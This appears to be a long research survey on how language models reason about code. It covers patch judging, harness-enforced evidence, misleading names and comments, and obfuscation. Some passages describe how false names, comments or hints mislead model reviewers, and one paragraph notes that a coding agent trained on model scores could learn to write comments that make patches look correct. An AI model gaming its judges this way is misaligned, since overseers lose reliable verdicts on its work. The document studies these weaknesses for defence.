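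DeepSeek-R1's written steps on one path resemble symbolic execution. The model counted the loop passes to work out that the input list had six items, collected the conditions along the path, and tried values until they met those conditions. It then traced the program again to check its answer.

Memory probably doesn't explain most of the original scores, although the puzzles are public and the models could have remembered the example inputs. When the researchers removed the test outcomes and loop counts from the paths, a remembered input would still have worked, yet o4-mini's score fell to 20.0%, and no other model did better. Without that information, a model has to infer each outcome from the line that runs next, which a traditional symbolic execution tool does automatically.

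Wang and colleagues had no established Python tool to compare the models with. CrossHair, one of the few available, needs the programmer to declare the type of every input, and PyExSMT can't handle classes or calls to outside code.

The researchers also asked models to classify 2,010 paths as possible, impossible or leading to a division by zero. Models could do this to some extent, but long reasoning sometimes led them to a wrong answer. On functions from real projects, showing a model the paths helped it write tests that ran more of the code, although many of its tests failed to run properly.

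### Models released in 2026

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. DexBench appeared in April 2026, but the newest models it tested, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and GPT-5 Mini, are from 2025. The call-graph results are even older. So these results can't show whether current models still miss items in long lists of influences or calls to functions held in variables.

Indirect evidence suggests that models have improved somewhat, since GPT-5.5 was much better than GPT-5.4 at predicting which tests fail. But even GPT-5.6 Sol often got program states inside loops wrong, and the older models in CoRe also had trouble with loops. The tests of the newer models concern single runs, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can list everything a program might do.

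An agent can avoid the problem by getting the facts from an analyser. *CMind* (Su and McMillan, 2026) does this to look for memory bugs in C programs. The model chooses whether it needs a call graph or a data flow, and Doxygen or Joern produces it. The agent located the bug in 15 of 20 reports with o4-mini and in 16 with GPT-5 mini. Most of these reports already included error messages or clear steps for reproducing the bug, and the agent tended to make mistakes when a report didn't show where the failure occurred.

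A model that uses a static analyser still has to query it correctly. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) tested four open models from 2024 on 20 requests about two Java projects, such as tracing how a user's input reaches a database. The best results came from Qwen 2.5 72B when it filled in a fixed form that ordinary software turned into a query for the analyser Joern, but it was still right only 58% of the time. It was right 43% of the time when it wrote the query itself, and 25% when it worked as an agent with several search tools.

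## Judging a change to a large codebase without running it

A patch lists lines to remove from a project's files and lines to replace them with. To judge a patch by reading it, a model must work out what the new lines do, which often depends on functions in other files, and predict whether the project's tests will pass. A bug fix usually comes with new tests, which fail on the old code and should pass on the patched code. The older tests should keep passing.

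Running the tests would show whether a change works, but someone first has to get the project to run. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated setup still works for only a limited share of projects, and that many private and older codebases lack a complete set of tests. The effort matters most in training coding agents, where a single run can involve judging about 100,000 patches, according to He and colleagues.

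A related task is to decide whether two patches behave alike, which Ugare and Chandra define as giving the same results on the project's tests. If one patch is a known good fix, the answer also shows whether the other is correct, at least on those tests.

Most accuracy figures for patches measure agreement with the tests, which is not quite the same as correctness because tests can miss real faults. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model judged 219 of 504 patches invalid even though they had passed the tests for their bug. Some of these verdicts were mistakes. For five patches, the model cited compilation errors, but the patches had run. People also disagree about patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a study in which five professional developers rated each of 189 patches and all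 five agreed on only 118.

### A function with a familiar name

The two Django patches that a model wrongly called equivalent, both meant for years before 1000, look like this:

```
def y(self):                                     # patch 1
    return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]

def y(self):                                     # patch 2
    return "%02d" % (self.data.year % 100)
```

With Python's built-in `format()`, the first patch would turn 476 into "0476" and keep the last two characters, "76". The second patch prints the remainder of 476 divided by 100, which is also "76".

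But Python looks up a name first inside the current function, then in the rest of the file, and then among its built-in functions. It therefore finds the file's own `format()`, which treats "04d" as a date pattern where `d` stands for the day of the month. The number 476 has no day, so Python stops with an `AttributeError`. The test for years before 1000 fails with the first patch and passes with the second.

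Nothing in the two patches reveals this. A model can find it only by looking up a function that it thinks it already knows.

### A template that asks for evidence

Ugare and Chandra tried to make models do such checks by giving them a form to fill in, a method they call semi-formal reasoning. The agent has to write down:

- what each patch changes and what the tests check
- for each new test, whether it will pass with each patch, with a trace through the code as the reason
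- a test that gives different results, if the verdict is "not equivalent", or an argument that no such test exists
- a conclusion that follows from these entries

They first tested it on 170 pairs of patches that other agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. They chose hard cases, including pairs that look alike but in which only one patch works. The agent, Claude Opus 4.5, could read the whole project and the tests but not run them.

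| | Plain agent | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs judged correctly | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Non-equivalent pairs judged correctly | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| All pairs | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Average number of steps | 10.1 | 28.2 |

The template helped much less with non-equivalent pairs, the ones a screener must catch. The percentages fit a set of 100 equivalent and 70 non-equivalent pairs. If so, the template cut false alarms over harmless differences from 22 to 7, but the number of missed differences fell only from 15 to 12, which could easily be due to chance. Using the template also took almost three times as many steps.

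A second test used 200 randomly sampled patches from an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro, half of them correct. The model compared each patch with the project's real fix and could also read the new tests.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, from the patches alone | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One answer, with the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Agent without template | 84.5% | 87.0% |
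| Agent with template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Measuring how similar the two patches' text was gave 73%, with the cut-off chosen to suit these same patches. Letting Opus 4.5 explore the project made no difference until it also had the template's instructions on what to look for. Ugare and Chandra don't give separate results for good and bad patches, so the 93% doesn't show how many bad patches the models accepted. The problems are also public, so the models may have seen the real fixes in training.

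Ugare and Chandra found three main kinds of error in the answers Opus 4.5 still got wrong with the template. Sometimes it assumed what a function did without tracing it, although the instructions required a trace. Sometimes it guessed how an outside library behaved from its function names because the source code wasn't available. Sometimes it found a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that the difference wouldn't affect any test.

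On 15 questions about Python, Java and C++ projects, the template raised Opus 4.5's score from 78.3% to 87.0% but left Sonnet 4.5's almost unchanged. The template can also make a wrong answer look better supported. Asked whether a program needed its check for a missing directory name, Opus 4.5 traced five functions and concluded that the check was needed, but missed later code that already handled the problem.

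Verdicts used for training may not need to be very accurate. An occasional wrong score does little harm among thousands of training examples, whereas one wrong approval can put a bug into a product. Zeng and colleagues trained a small model (nine billion parameters) to compare patches with a known fix. It writes questions about each patch, searches the project for answers and then gives a score. A coding agent they trained on these scores solved 62.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.4% for an agent trained on real test results.

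### Why reviewers approve bad patches

An ordinary reviewer has no known fix to compare a patch with. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection whose fixes average 107 lines across four files. Three models wrote patches. A second agent based on the same model then read each patch and the project, without being able to run anything, and estimated the chance that the patch worked.

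GPT-5.2-Codex gave its patches a 73% chance of working on average, but only 35% of them worked. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% when 22% worked, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% when 27% worked. The estimates barely separated working patches from failing ones. In a random pair of one working and one failing patch, the working patch got the higher estimate 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, and guessing would give 50%.

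Telling the reviewers to look for bugs made them less optimistic. The share of failing patches that they gave at least a 70% chance of passing fell from 72% to 45%. One failing patch was supposed to make a book catalogue return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer read further, found that another function would leave the identifier out of the response, and gave it 25%. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad patches by almost the same amount, so it didn't get better at telling them apart. Gemini and Claude seemed to improve a little, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

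One reason for the excess approval is that a patch shows what its author changed but not what the author forgot. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, examined 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix bugs in Python projects. Tests showed that 101 were defective, and 76 of those had left out something necessary. One patch was supposed to make Django reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of search. It added this condition:

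```
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
```

Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the code still accepts 1, even though the condition looks right and the patch came with a new test.

Guo and colleagues had six older or smaller models review such patches. In a first set of 11 defective and 21 acceptable patches, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defective ones when it saw only the changes. Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine patches that had left something out. The researchers then added an unchecked, organised summary of the requirements and possible omissions. With this summary, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective patches but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones.

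Results from the project's official tests improved both rates for five of the six reviewers, and two of them judged all 122 remaining attempts correctly. The same tests had determined the right answers, which makes this result less impressive. Good tests are also hard to replace. When Guo and colleagues used model-written tests and automatic error checks instead of the official results, the reviewer caught 76% of the defective attempts but rejected 66% of the acceptable ones.

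Models sometimes lean towards rejection. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether correct and faulty versions of the same short functions met a written requirement. When GPT-4o could answer only yes or no, it rejected 26% of the correct functions in the HumanEval set. It rejected 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73% when it had to propose a fix as well. It almost never accepted a faulty function with any of these prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate also rose, from 26% to 36%. Nearly half of the explanations for wrong rejections claimed a flaw in the logic, often without giving an input that would show it.

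A fault in a patch may depend on code elsewhere, while a short function contains everything the reviewer needs. That could explain why the models in Jin and Chen's test noticed faults more readily. The wording of the prompt also matters. In the CoRe test of data dependence, asking for a full chain of steps produced more false alarms. Anyone who uses a model as a reviewer would have to measure both missed faults and false alarms with the exact prompt and kind of code they plan to use.

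Newer models still approve many patches that don't work. In *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), teams of agents had to review, approve and sign off each patch. Of the patches that completed this process, 37% solved the task with GPT-6.1 Sol and 27% with Claude Opus 5.5. These results make the models look worse at judging behaviour than they are, because many of the patches contained stray lines that prevented the test system from applying them, so their tests never ran.

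### Letting ordinary software decide what counts as evidence

A template asks a model for evidence but can't make sure that the model supplies it. He and colleagues built a system called AgInt in which the harness, the ordinary software around the model, enforces the rules. The model decides what to investigate and submits each finding as a separate record. The harness accepts or refuses the record and grades each part of the case:

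| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Open | Nothing yet |
| Filled | The model has written something |
| Cited | The text names a file and line that exist |
| Witnessed | The harness has run the code and observed the failure |

When the model proposes a verdict, the harness checks it against the records. It blocks "accept" if the model has recorded that any test will fail, and it blocks every verdict while a required analysis is missing. Accepting a patch takes more work than rejecting it, because the model must first recheck the test result it is least sure of, confirm that the tests it traced exist, and account for those it didn't trace. The harness keeps the accepted records so that someone can later repeat its checks without the model.

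He and colleagues tested AgInt on 128 patches from SWE-bench-Live, half good and half bad. The models could read the project, the patch and the tests, but had no known fix and could not run code. The main score was F1 for rejecting bad patches:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A rejection counts as a warning here, so recall is the share of bad patches that the model rejects. A run that ended without a verdict counts as a wrong answer.

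| Model | F1, plain agent | F1, Ugare and Chandra's template | F1, AgInt | Accuracy, plain agent | Accuracy, AgInt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.598 | 0.583 | 0.654 | 69.5% | 70.8% |
| GLM-5 | 0.256 | 0.268 | 0.543 | 54.7% | 63.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.171 | 0.162 | 0.494 | 54.7% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.496 | 6.2% | 42.7% |

The F1 and accuracy scores together imply how many good and bad patches each model rejected. The plain GLM-5 agent rejected 10 of the 64 bad patches and 4 good ones. With AgInt, it rejected about 28 bad patches and 12 good ones. Opus 4.8 rejected 29 bad patches and 4 good ones without AgInt, and about 35 bad and 9 good with it, though He et al. don't claim that AgInt had any effect on this model. Even the strongest model in the test, with the strictest rules, let through almost half of the bad patches.

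Qwen3-Next-80B's F1 of 0.032 is a poor measure of its judgement, because most of its plain runs ended without a verdict. This is also why its accuracy was 6.2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. AgInt mainly got the model to reach a verdict. F1 also has a weakness here, because a reviewer that rejected every patch would score 0.667, higher than any model in the table, with an accuracy of only 50%.

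Ugare and Chandra's template made almost no difference in this test, although it had clearly helped in their own. Their test used other models, which compared two patches, while here the models judged a single patch. He and colleagues also ran the plain agents and the template only once each, so small differences between them mean little. In a further experiment with GLM-5, storing the template's entries as permanent records raised F1 from 0.268 to 0.301. A new template and the check on verdicts raised it to 0.383. It reached 0.543 with the extra requirements for accepting a patch and the removal of search results the model no longer needed.

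A second set, DeepSWE, was harder. It has 200 patches for recent tasks whose typical solution is 844 lines long, and it pairs each good attempt with a bad one by the same agent at the same task. GLM-5's F1 was 0.104 without AgInt and 0.173 with it, which means it caught about 6 of the 100 bad patches without AgInt and about 10 with it. Opus 4.8 caught about 40 without AgInt and about 47 with it. Part of that increase may come from an extra check that He and colleagues designed with this benchmark in mind.

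### Citing a line or reproducing a failure

In both patch tests, the highest grade a model could earn was "cited". The harness checks that the cited line exists but not that the model has understood it. In the Django case, a model could cite the line that calls `format()`, wrongly say that this is Python's built-in function, and still be graded "cited". GPT-5 made a similar error when it gave invalid witnesses for programs that it correctly said could run forever.

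A "witnessed" record is much stronger evidence because the failure actually occurred in the harness. He and colleagues required this grade in their experiment with null dereferences, where two static analysers had produced 475 warnings about Java projects. The harness confirmed 293 of them, accepting a crash only if it began at exactly the suspected line.

The model, GLM-5, used AgInt for this. With an ordinary command line, it reproduced 253 of the failures, 40 fewer than with AgInt. Both agents could run code, so the difference comes from how AgInt organises the work, not from running code instead of citing it. AgInt also needed fewer runs and cost $3.66 per warning instead of $8.83. For another kind of bug, files that a program opens and never closes, the results were nearly equal, at 62 and 58 of 117.

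He and colleagues tested whether the harness would confirm bugs that weren't there, using 142 pairs of small programs, one faulty and one repaired. The harness confirmed all 142 faults and none in the repaired programs, although GLM-5 had submitted attempts for 138 of the repaired ones. GLM-5 had caught only 10 of 64 bad patches by reading. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but here the harness rejected the model's mistaken claims because it checked each claim by running the code.

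The 182 warnings that GLM-5 couldn't reproduce with AgInt may still be real bugs, so failing to reproduce a scanner's warning doesn't justify dismissing it. A reproduced crash doesn't prove that the bug matters in practice, since ordinary users may have no way to reach the faulty line.

### Checking a model's argument with logic

Another approach is to check whether a model's conclusion follows from what it says about the code. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), an agent first answered a question in ordinary language. A model then translated the code and explanation into simple facts, such as "the value set on line 1 reaches line 3" or "line 6 runs only if the test on line 5 succeeds". These are the data and control dependences that static analysers compute. Soufflé, a program that applies logical rules to facts, then checked whether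 these facts supported the answer.

In one question, two pieces of C++ code differed in a single test, where one called `has_value()` and the other called `IsEmpty()`. The agent assumed from the names that these functions were exact opposites and wrongly said that the two pieces were equivalent. It repeated the mistake even after it saw the definitions. Soufflé's rules treated calls to differently named functions as different, so the check rejected the answer.

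Another question concerned two versions of a loop that searches a piece of text:

```
for (i = start; str[i] != 0 && i < len; i++)     /* version 1 */
for (i = start; i < len && str[i] != 0; i++)     /* version 2 */
```

C evaluates the conditions from left to right and stops at the first one that is false. If `start` lies beyond the end of the text, version 1 reads memory outside the text before checking the length, while version 2 checks the length first and stops. The agent called the versions equivalent, but the extracted facts included the different order, and the check caught the error.

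Across 20 such questions, the agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave eight wrong answers. The check caught six, in all of which the agent had called different programs equivalent. In the other two, the agent wrongly said that equivalent programs differed, and the check accepted the answer. The check also rejected three correct answers, including one about replacing a `switch` statement with an equivalent series of `if` statements. It confirmed only three of the eight equivalent pairs, but it never approved a pair that differed. That balance is useful for a screener that must not let bad changes through, but the sample is small, and Sistla and colleagues picked the questions by hand, choosing 15 of them because their rules could handle the code.

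The method also failed to confirm many valid explanations of real bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. Gemini 2.0 Flash explained 20 of these bugs five times each, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations to be valid. The check confirmed 18 of the 88 when the model extracted the facts from each explanation once, and 36 when it repeated the extraction five times and combined the results. These 36 covered 13 of the 20 bugs. Most of the unconfirmed explanations failed because the model's extraction left out facts that its own explanation contained.

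Soufflé checks only whether the answer follows from the facts, and the facts come from a model. If the model misreads a line and outputs a false fact, a wrong answer can pass the check. Sistla and colleagues suggest taking facts from a compiler or a static analyser such as CodeQL and comparing them with the model's, but leave this to future work.

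## Misleading names, comments and familiar patterns

The agent that took `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()` for exact opposites made the same mistake as the model that misread Django's `format()`. Both inferred what a function does from its name. A computer uses a name only to find the thing it refers to, and it skips comments altogether. To a person or a language model, names and comments are also evidence of what the code does, and evidence can be false. This harmless function shows how:

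```
def largest(numbers):          # returns the largest number
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n < best:
            best = n
    return best
```

For the list 4, 9, 2, the function returns 2, because the test `n < best` makes it keep the smallest number. The `<` is the only sign of this. The name and the comment both suggest 9, as does the loop, which has the same shape as many functions that do find a maximum.

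Researchers have tested models both by replacing accurate names with neutral ones and by adding false text. If accuracy falls with neutral names, the model was relying on the real ones. A much larger drop with false names means the model is following them even where the code contradicts them.

### False comments and hints

In *CODECRASH*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested output prediction on the 800 CRUXEval functions and on 479 questions from LiveCodeBench, which uses people's solutions to programming puzzles. They removed all existing comments, then made seven changes that did not affect what the code computes. Four changed the structure or names, and the other three added false comments, printed messages or hints. The comments and messages were general remarks that contradict the code, while the hints were plausible but wrong statements about what the program does.

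The table gives the average loss in percentage points for 17 models from 2024 and early 2025, all answering at once:

| Change | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Rewritten conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Added irrelevant code | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| All three together | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| False printed messages | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| Plausible wrong hints | 7.1 | 17.8 |

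Switching to neutral names lowered scores more on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval, because LiveCodeBench's functions have descriptive names, while CRUXEval's are all called `f`. The switch lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's LiveCodeBench score by 17 points. False comments lowered scores about as much as all three structural changes combined, although they didn't change any executable code.

Some of this drop in accuracy could come from clutter, since none of the seven changes adds accurate or neutral comments for comparison. Clutter is a less likely explanation, though, because on LiveCodeBench the hints lower accuracy more than comments spread through the whole program do, even though the hints appear only at the start of a function or at its return statements.

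Models differed in which text misled them. On LiveCodeBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34 points to false comments and 13 to hints, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 to false comments and 32 to hints. A model that handles one kind of false text well may therefore still be misled by another.

Some tasks can also hide the effect of misleading text. False comments and messages did no harm on average in input prediction, where any working input counts as correct. Lam and colleagues found that they sometimes led models to a shortcut that happened to give a valid answer.

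### Reasoning helps, but not always

When the 17 models worked step by step, their average loss from hints fell from 20% of original accuracy to 6%, and their loss from false comments fell from 24% to 15%. The loss from false printed messages fell only from 24% to 20%. Unlike comments, these messages are part of what the program executes, and the models often copied them into their reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost more when it worked step by step, 42% compared with 32%.

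Lam and colleagues also told three of the models to ignore comments and anything else that isn't code. This made almost no difference when the models answered immediately. When DeepSeek V3 reasoned step by step, the instruction raised its accuracy on code with false comments from 70% to 82%, still below its 92% on clean code.

Three models with a built-in reasoning mode got almost everything right on clean code. Wrong hints affected them in different ways, as these results for LiveCodeBench show:

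| Model and setting | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with hints | Average reasoning tokens, clean | Average reasoning tokens, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 99.0% | 79.3% | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high | 100% | 71.6% | 1,084 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 97.9% | 1,518 | 3,713 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B still reached the right answer almost every time, but they wrote more than twice as much to do so. More reasoning made o3-mini's results worse. At its high setting, it wrote over three times as much as on clean code and wrongly answered more than a quarter of the questions. The scores don't show why the hints misled o3-mini but not the other two models.

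On four of the 479 questions, QwQ-32B wrote more than 32,000 tokens. In one case, it calculated the correct output early, then came to the hint, repeatedly rechecked its work, and ended by writing "Hmm" over 12,000 times. A wrong comment can make a review slower and more expensive even when the model has already found the right answer.

### Names from another function

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested language models for "lexical superstition", their term for giving names too much weight. They prepared four versions of each function that differed only in their names: the original names, similar names, neutral placeholders such as `var0`, and names from an unrelated function. They renamed only what the function itself defines, so all four versions behaved identically.

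In one test, a model saw a function with false names taken from another function. It had to choose which of two descriptions, one of each function, matched the code it saw. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Own names | Neutral names | False names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
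| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the models did as well with neutral names as with the real ones, so the code alone gave them enough information. With false names, they chose the wrong description 21% to 27% of the time, even though the code still contained that information. They must have given the names more weight than the code.

The same thing happened when models had to finish a function from its first few lines. One function calculated how far the numbers in a list lie from their average. When its names were replaced with those from a function that counts odd and even numbers, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote code to do that instead. False names reduced the four models' share of working completions by 17% to 34%. Neutral names reduced it by at most 6%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with them than with the original names.

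Shen and colleagues found that replacing only a function's name reduced the quality of summaries more than replacing only the name of a parameter or local variable, even though a function's name usually appears just once in its own code.

Warnings and retraining helped only partly. The researchers showed models examples of renamed code and asked them to replace suspicious names before answering. This improved the summaries of falsely named code, but they were still worse than summaries of the original code. Training three small models on code with neutral names had a similar effect but also made them worse at summarising ordinary code.

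Names mattered much less when nearby code made the answer clear. Shen and colleagues picked 317 variables whose type follows from the surrounding operations, such as a variable that the program sets to 0 and then increases. Giving such a variable a false name changed accuracy by less than three points, and one model's accuracy rose.

None of the models in these naming tests had a reasoning mode, and all are now old. Evidence on newer models is mixed and covers neutral or random names, not false ones. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 did much worse on CRUXEval after renaming, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) found the opposite on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5.2 did slightly better after renaming and Gemini 3 fell from 100%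 to 68%.

The second study's figures are hard to interpret. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska let most models try again after a wrong answer, and they created up to two renamed versions of each program, which may have given a model two chances to get it right. Gemini 3 scored 77% on the unchanged CRUXEval functions in their test, compared with 99% in the other study, so something besides names was probably lowering its score.

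*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports that misleading names increase the number of mistakes that models make with high confidence, so a reviewer can't count on a misled model to sound unsure.

### Familiar patterns

Code can look familiar even when its names reveal nothing. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) studied how five open models represent common patterns internally. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify a variable's job from the numbers a model computes as it processes the code. These jobs include keeping the best value so far, as `best` does in the example above, and adding up a total.

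Giving the variable a neutral name lowered the probes' scores by at most 1.7 points out of 100. But when the researchers changed the code so that the variable no longer had its original role, the probes still predicted that role in 68% to 71% of cases.

The edits did have some effect on the models' representations, since the probe scored the original code higher for the job than the edited code in 81% to 88% of pairs. But the edits didn't lower the score below the probe's cut-off. That cut-off belongs to the probe, not the model, so this result doesn't prove that the models would misjudge the code if asked about it. It does suggest that these models represent code that resembles a familiar pattern in much the same way after the pattern has stopped working.

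### Rules that contradict habit

In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rely on habit by changing what the symbols of a programming language mean. They gave models the complete formal rules of a small language similar to C, followed by a program. The model had to say whether the program would run without an error and, if not, which rule it broke. The test used 491 working programs and five faulty versions of each, with errors such as dividing by zero or using a variable that doesn't exist.

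In one variant of the language, the researchers swapped the meanings of familiar symbols. There `+` means subtraction, `*` means division and `<` means "greater than". Under these rules, the following line divides by zero and stops the program:

```
a = 3045 * 0;
```

Someone reading out of habit would say that the code sets `a` to 0. Another variant replaced both the operators and keywords such as `while` and `break` with unfamiliar symbols. A model that applied the rules it was given would do equally well on every variant.

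The table shows three of the best models, all of which wrote out their reasoning. The short programs have a median length of 19 lines, and the long, computer-generated ones have a median of 786. Random answers would score about 17%.

| Model | Short: usual | Short: swapped | Short: new symbols | Long: usual | Long: swapped | Long: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99% | 77% | 98% | 89% | 58% | 68% |
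| Ministral 3 14B | 99% | 79% | 91% | 88% | 54% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99% | 81% | 72% | 73% | 48% | 24% |

These figures are for one of two notations in which the researchers wrote the rules. The other gave broadly similar results on short programs.

DeepSeek-Qwen 32B could apply rules to unfamiliar symbols, losing only one point on short programs that used them, but it lost 22 points when the rules contradicted a symbol's usual meaning. Much of that loss may come from programs that divide by zero. Working programs and five kinds of faulty program each make up a sixth of the test, so a model that missed every division by zero would lose about 17 points. Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy on division by zero dropped when they swapped the symbols.

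Many of the weaker models also seem unable to work reliably from written rules alone. Across all the models, the median loss on short programs was 19 points with swapped symbols and 32 with new ones. If habit were the only obstacle, new symbols should have been easier. Part of the difference comes from the design, because the swapped variant leaves `while`, `break` and `continue` unchanged, and two of the five errors depend on those words.

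Models had to cite the exact rule a program broke, so DeepSeek-Qwen 32B failed on one five-line program where it correctly identified the error but gave the neighbouring rule number. More often, the models failed by labelling a faulty program as error-free, which is a worse mistake when screening code.

Marinov and colleagues tested only open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also included closed models. The models had to give the final values of all variables under the same kinds of rules. On short programs with swapped symbols, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% to 98%, almost as high as with the usual meanings. GPT-5 mini fell from nearly 100% to 79%. GPT-4o mini, working step by step, fell from 78% to 2% in one of the notations, which means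 it ignored the new rules almost completely.

A strong model can therefore follow the rules it is given instead of the usual meanings, at least in short programs. On long generated programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score dropped from 69% with the usual meanings to 26% or 39% with swapped meanings, depending on the notation. It may still have followed the new rules at most steps, since one mistake among hundreds of steps is enough to make the final values wrong.

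Programmers often give familiar names a local meaning, as Django does with `format()`, and many languages let them redefine `+`, though ordinary software rarely makes `*` mean division. To predict what such code will do, a model has to use the project's definition rather than the meaning most common in its training data.

### When a name is good evidence

One can reply that relying on names is sensible. Programmers choose names to help each other, so most names are accurate, and a model that uses them will usually be right more often than one that doesn't. On this view, an experiment with false names tests models on code that few people would write. Shen and colleagues accept that relying on names is sensible and do not suggest that models should ignore them. They also cite research in which good names helped people find bugs and misleading cues gave people a false first impression.

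This is a fair defence for code whose author wants readers to understand it. How much a name is worth as evidence depends on why the author chose it, as Bayes' rule shows. If a function has a reassuring name, then

- odds that it is harmless, given the name = odds before reading the name × (share of harmless functions with such names / share of harmful functions with such names)

Suppose that 99 of every 100 functions are harmless, so the odds that a function is harmless are 99 to 1. If 90% of harmless functions have reassuring names but only 10% of harmful ones do, a reassuring name multiplies those odds by nine, to 891 to 1. But someone who writes harmful code on purpose can give it a reassuring name every time. If all harmful functions have such names, the same name multiplies the odds by 0.9, to about 89 to 1, so it is no longer a reason to trust the function.

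A model learns how far to trust names mostly from honestly written code. High accuracy on such code is weak evidence of accuracy on code from someone who wants a particular verdict, because that person controls the model's input. For example, someone who publishes a malicious package wants it judged safe. A milder case is a coding agent that learns from a model's scores, which could learn to write comments that make its patches look correct whether or not they are.

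Recent models still tend to accept what people say about code. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) asked models whether review comments on real projects were technically trustworthy. Of the 359 comments, 130 were plausible but wrong, and the strongest model, GLM-5.3, identified only 27 of these as wrong. The models were much better at confirming correct comments. A plausible comment is easy to accept without checking, but rejecting a wrong one may require looking up a function elsewhere in the project.

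A screener could delete the comments and replace the names before a model reads the code. This also removes true information, which lowered the models' scores by 8 points on code with descriptive names in Lam and colleagues' test. That is probably not worthwhile when reviewing a colleague's work. It looks more useful for code from strangers, because neutral names hardly changed how often three of Shen and colleagues' four models picked the right description, while false names lowered their scores by 20 points or more. But neutral names don't protect a model when the structure of the code is misleading too.

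## Obfuscated code

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it is hard to understand but behaves exactly as before. It can hinder even a reader who ignores misleading names and comments and follows the code itself.

Much obfuscation is lawful. Companies obfuscate the programs they ship to protect trade secrets and make tampering harder. People may also have good reasons to read such code. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists maintenance, migration, audits and the investigation of security incidents. Malware authors use the same techniques to avoid detection, so obfuscation alone doesn't show that a program is malicious.

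### Four classes of change

*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li et al., 2025) sorts 19 obfuscation techniques into three classes: layout, data and control flow. The paper puts virtualisation in the control-flow class, but virtualisation works so differently from the rest that it needs its own description.

Layout obfuscation alters names, comments and spacing but not what the program does, so a reader has to work out the purpose of each part from the code alone.

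Encoded data is a number or piece of text that the program stores in another form and converts back when needed. A reader has to do the same conversion to learn, for instance, which address the program contacts.

Control-flow changes disguise the order in which steps run. One kind is the opaque predicate, which *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) describes as a condition with a fixed outcome that a static analyser can't easily work out. One of its branches never runs, but a reader or analyser that can't tell which one has to consider both. Another kind, control-flow flattening, cuts the program into blocks and adds a dispatcher that chooses which block runs next. The blocks still run in the original order, but the layout of the code no longer shows it. The reader has to track the value the dispatcher uses as well as the program's other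 values.

Virtualisation translates the program into instructions for an invented machine and adds an interpreter that runs them. The interpreter's code reveals little about what the program does, because it could run many other programs too. A reader has to learn the invented instructions before reading the program written in them.

### The same functions for students and models

In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict what short functions return. They used ten functions in Python and ten in JavaScript, each under 15 lines before obfuscation, and made five versions of each. Every student answered 12 questions and never saw the same function twice.

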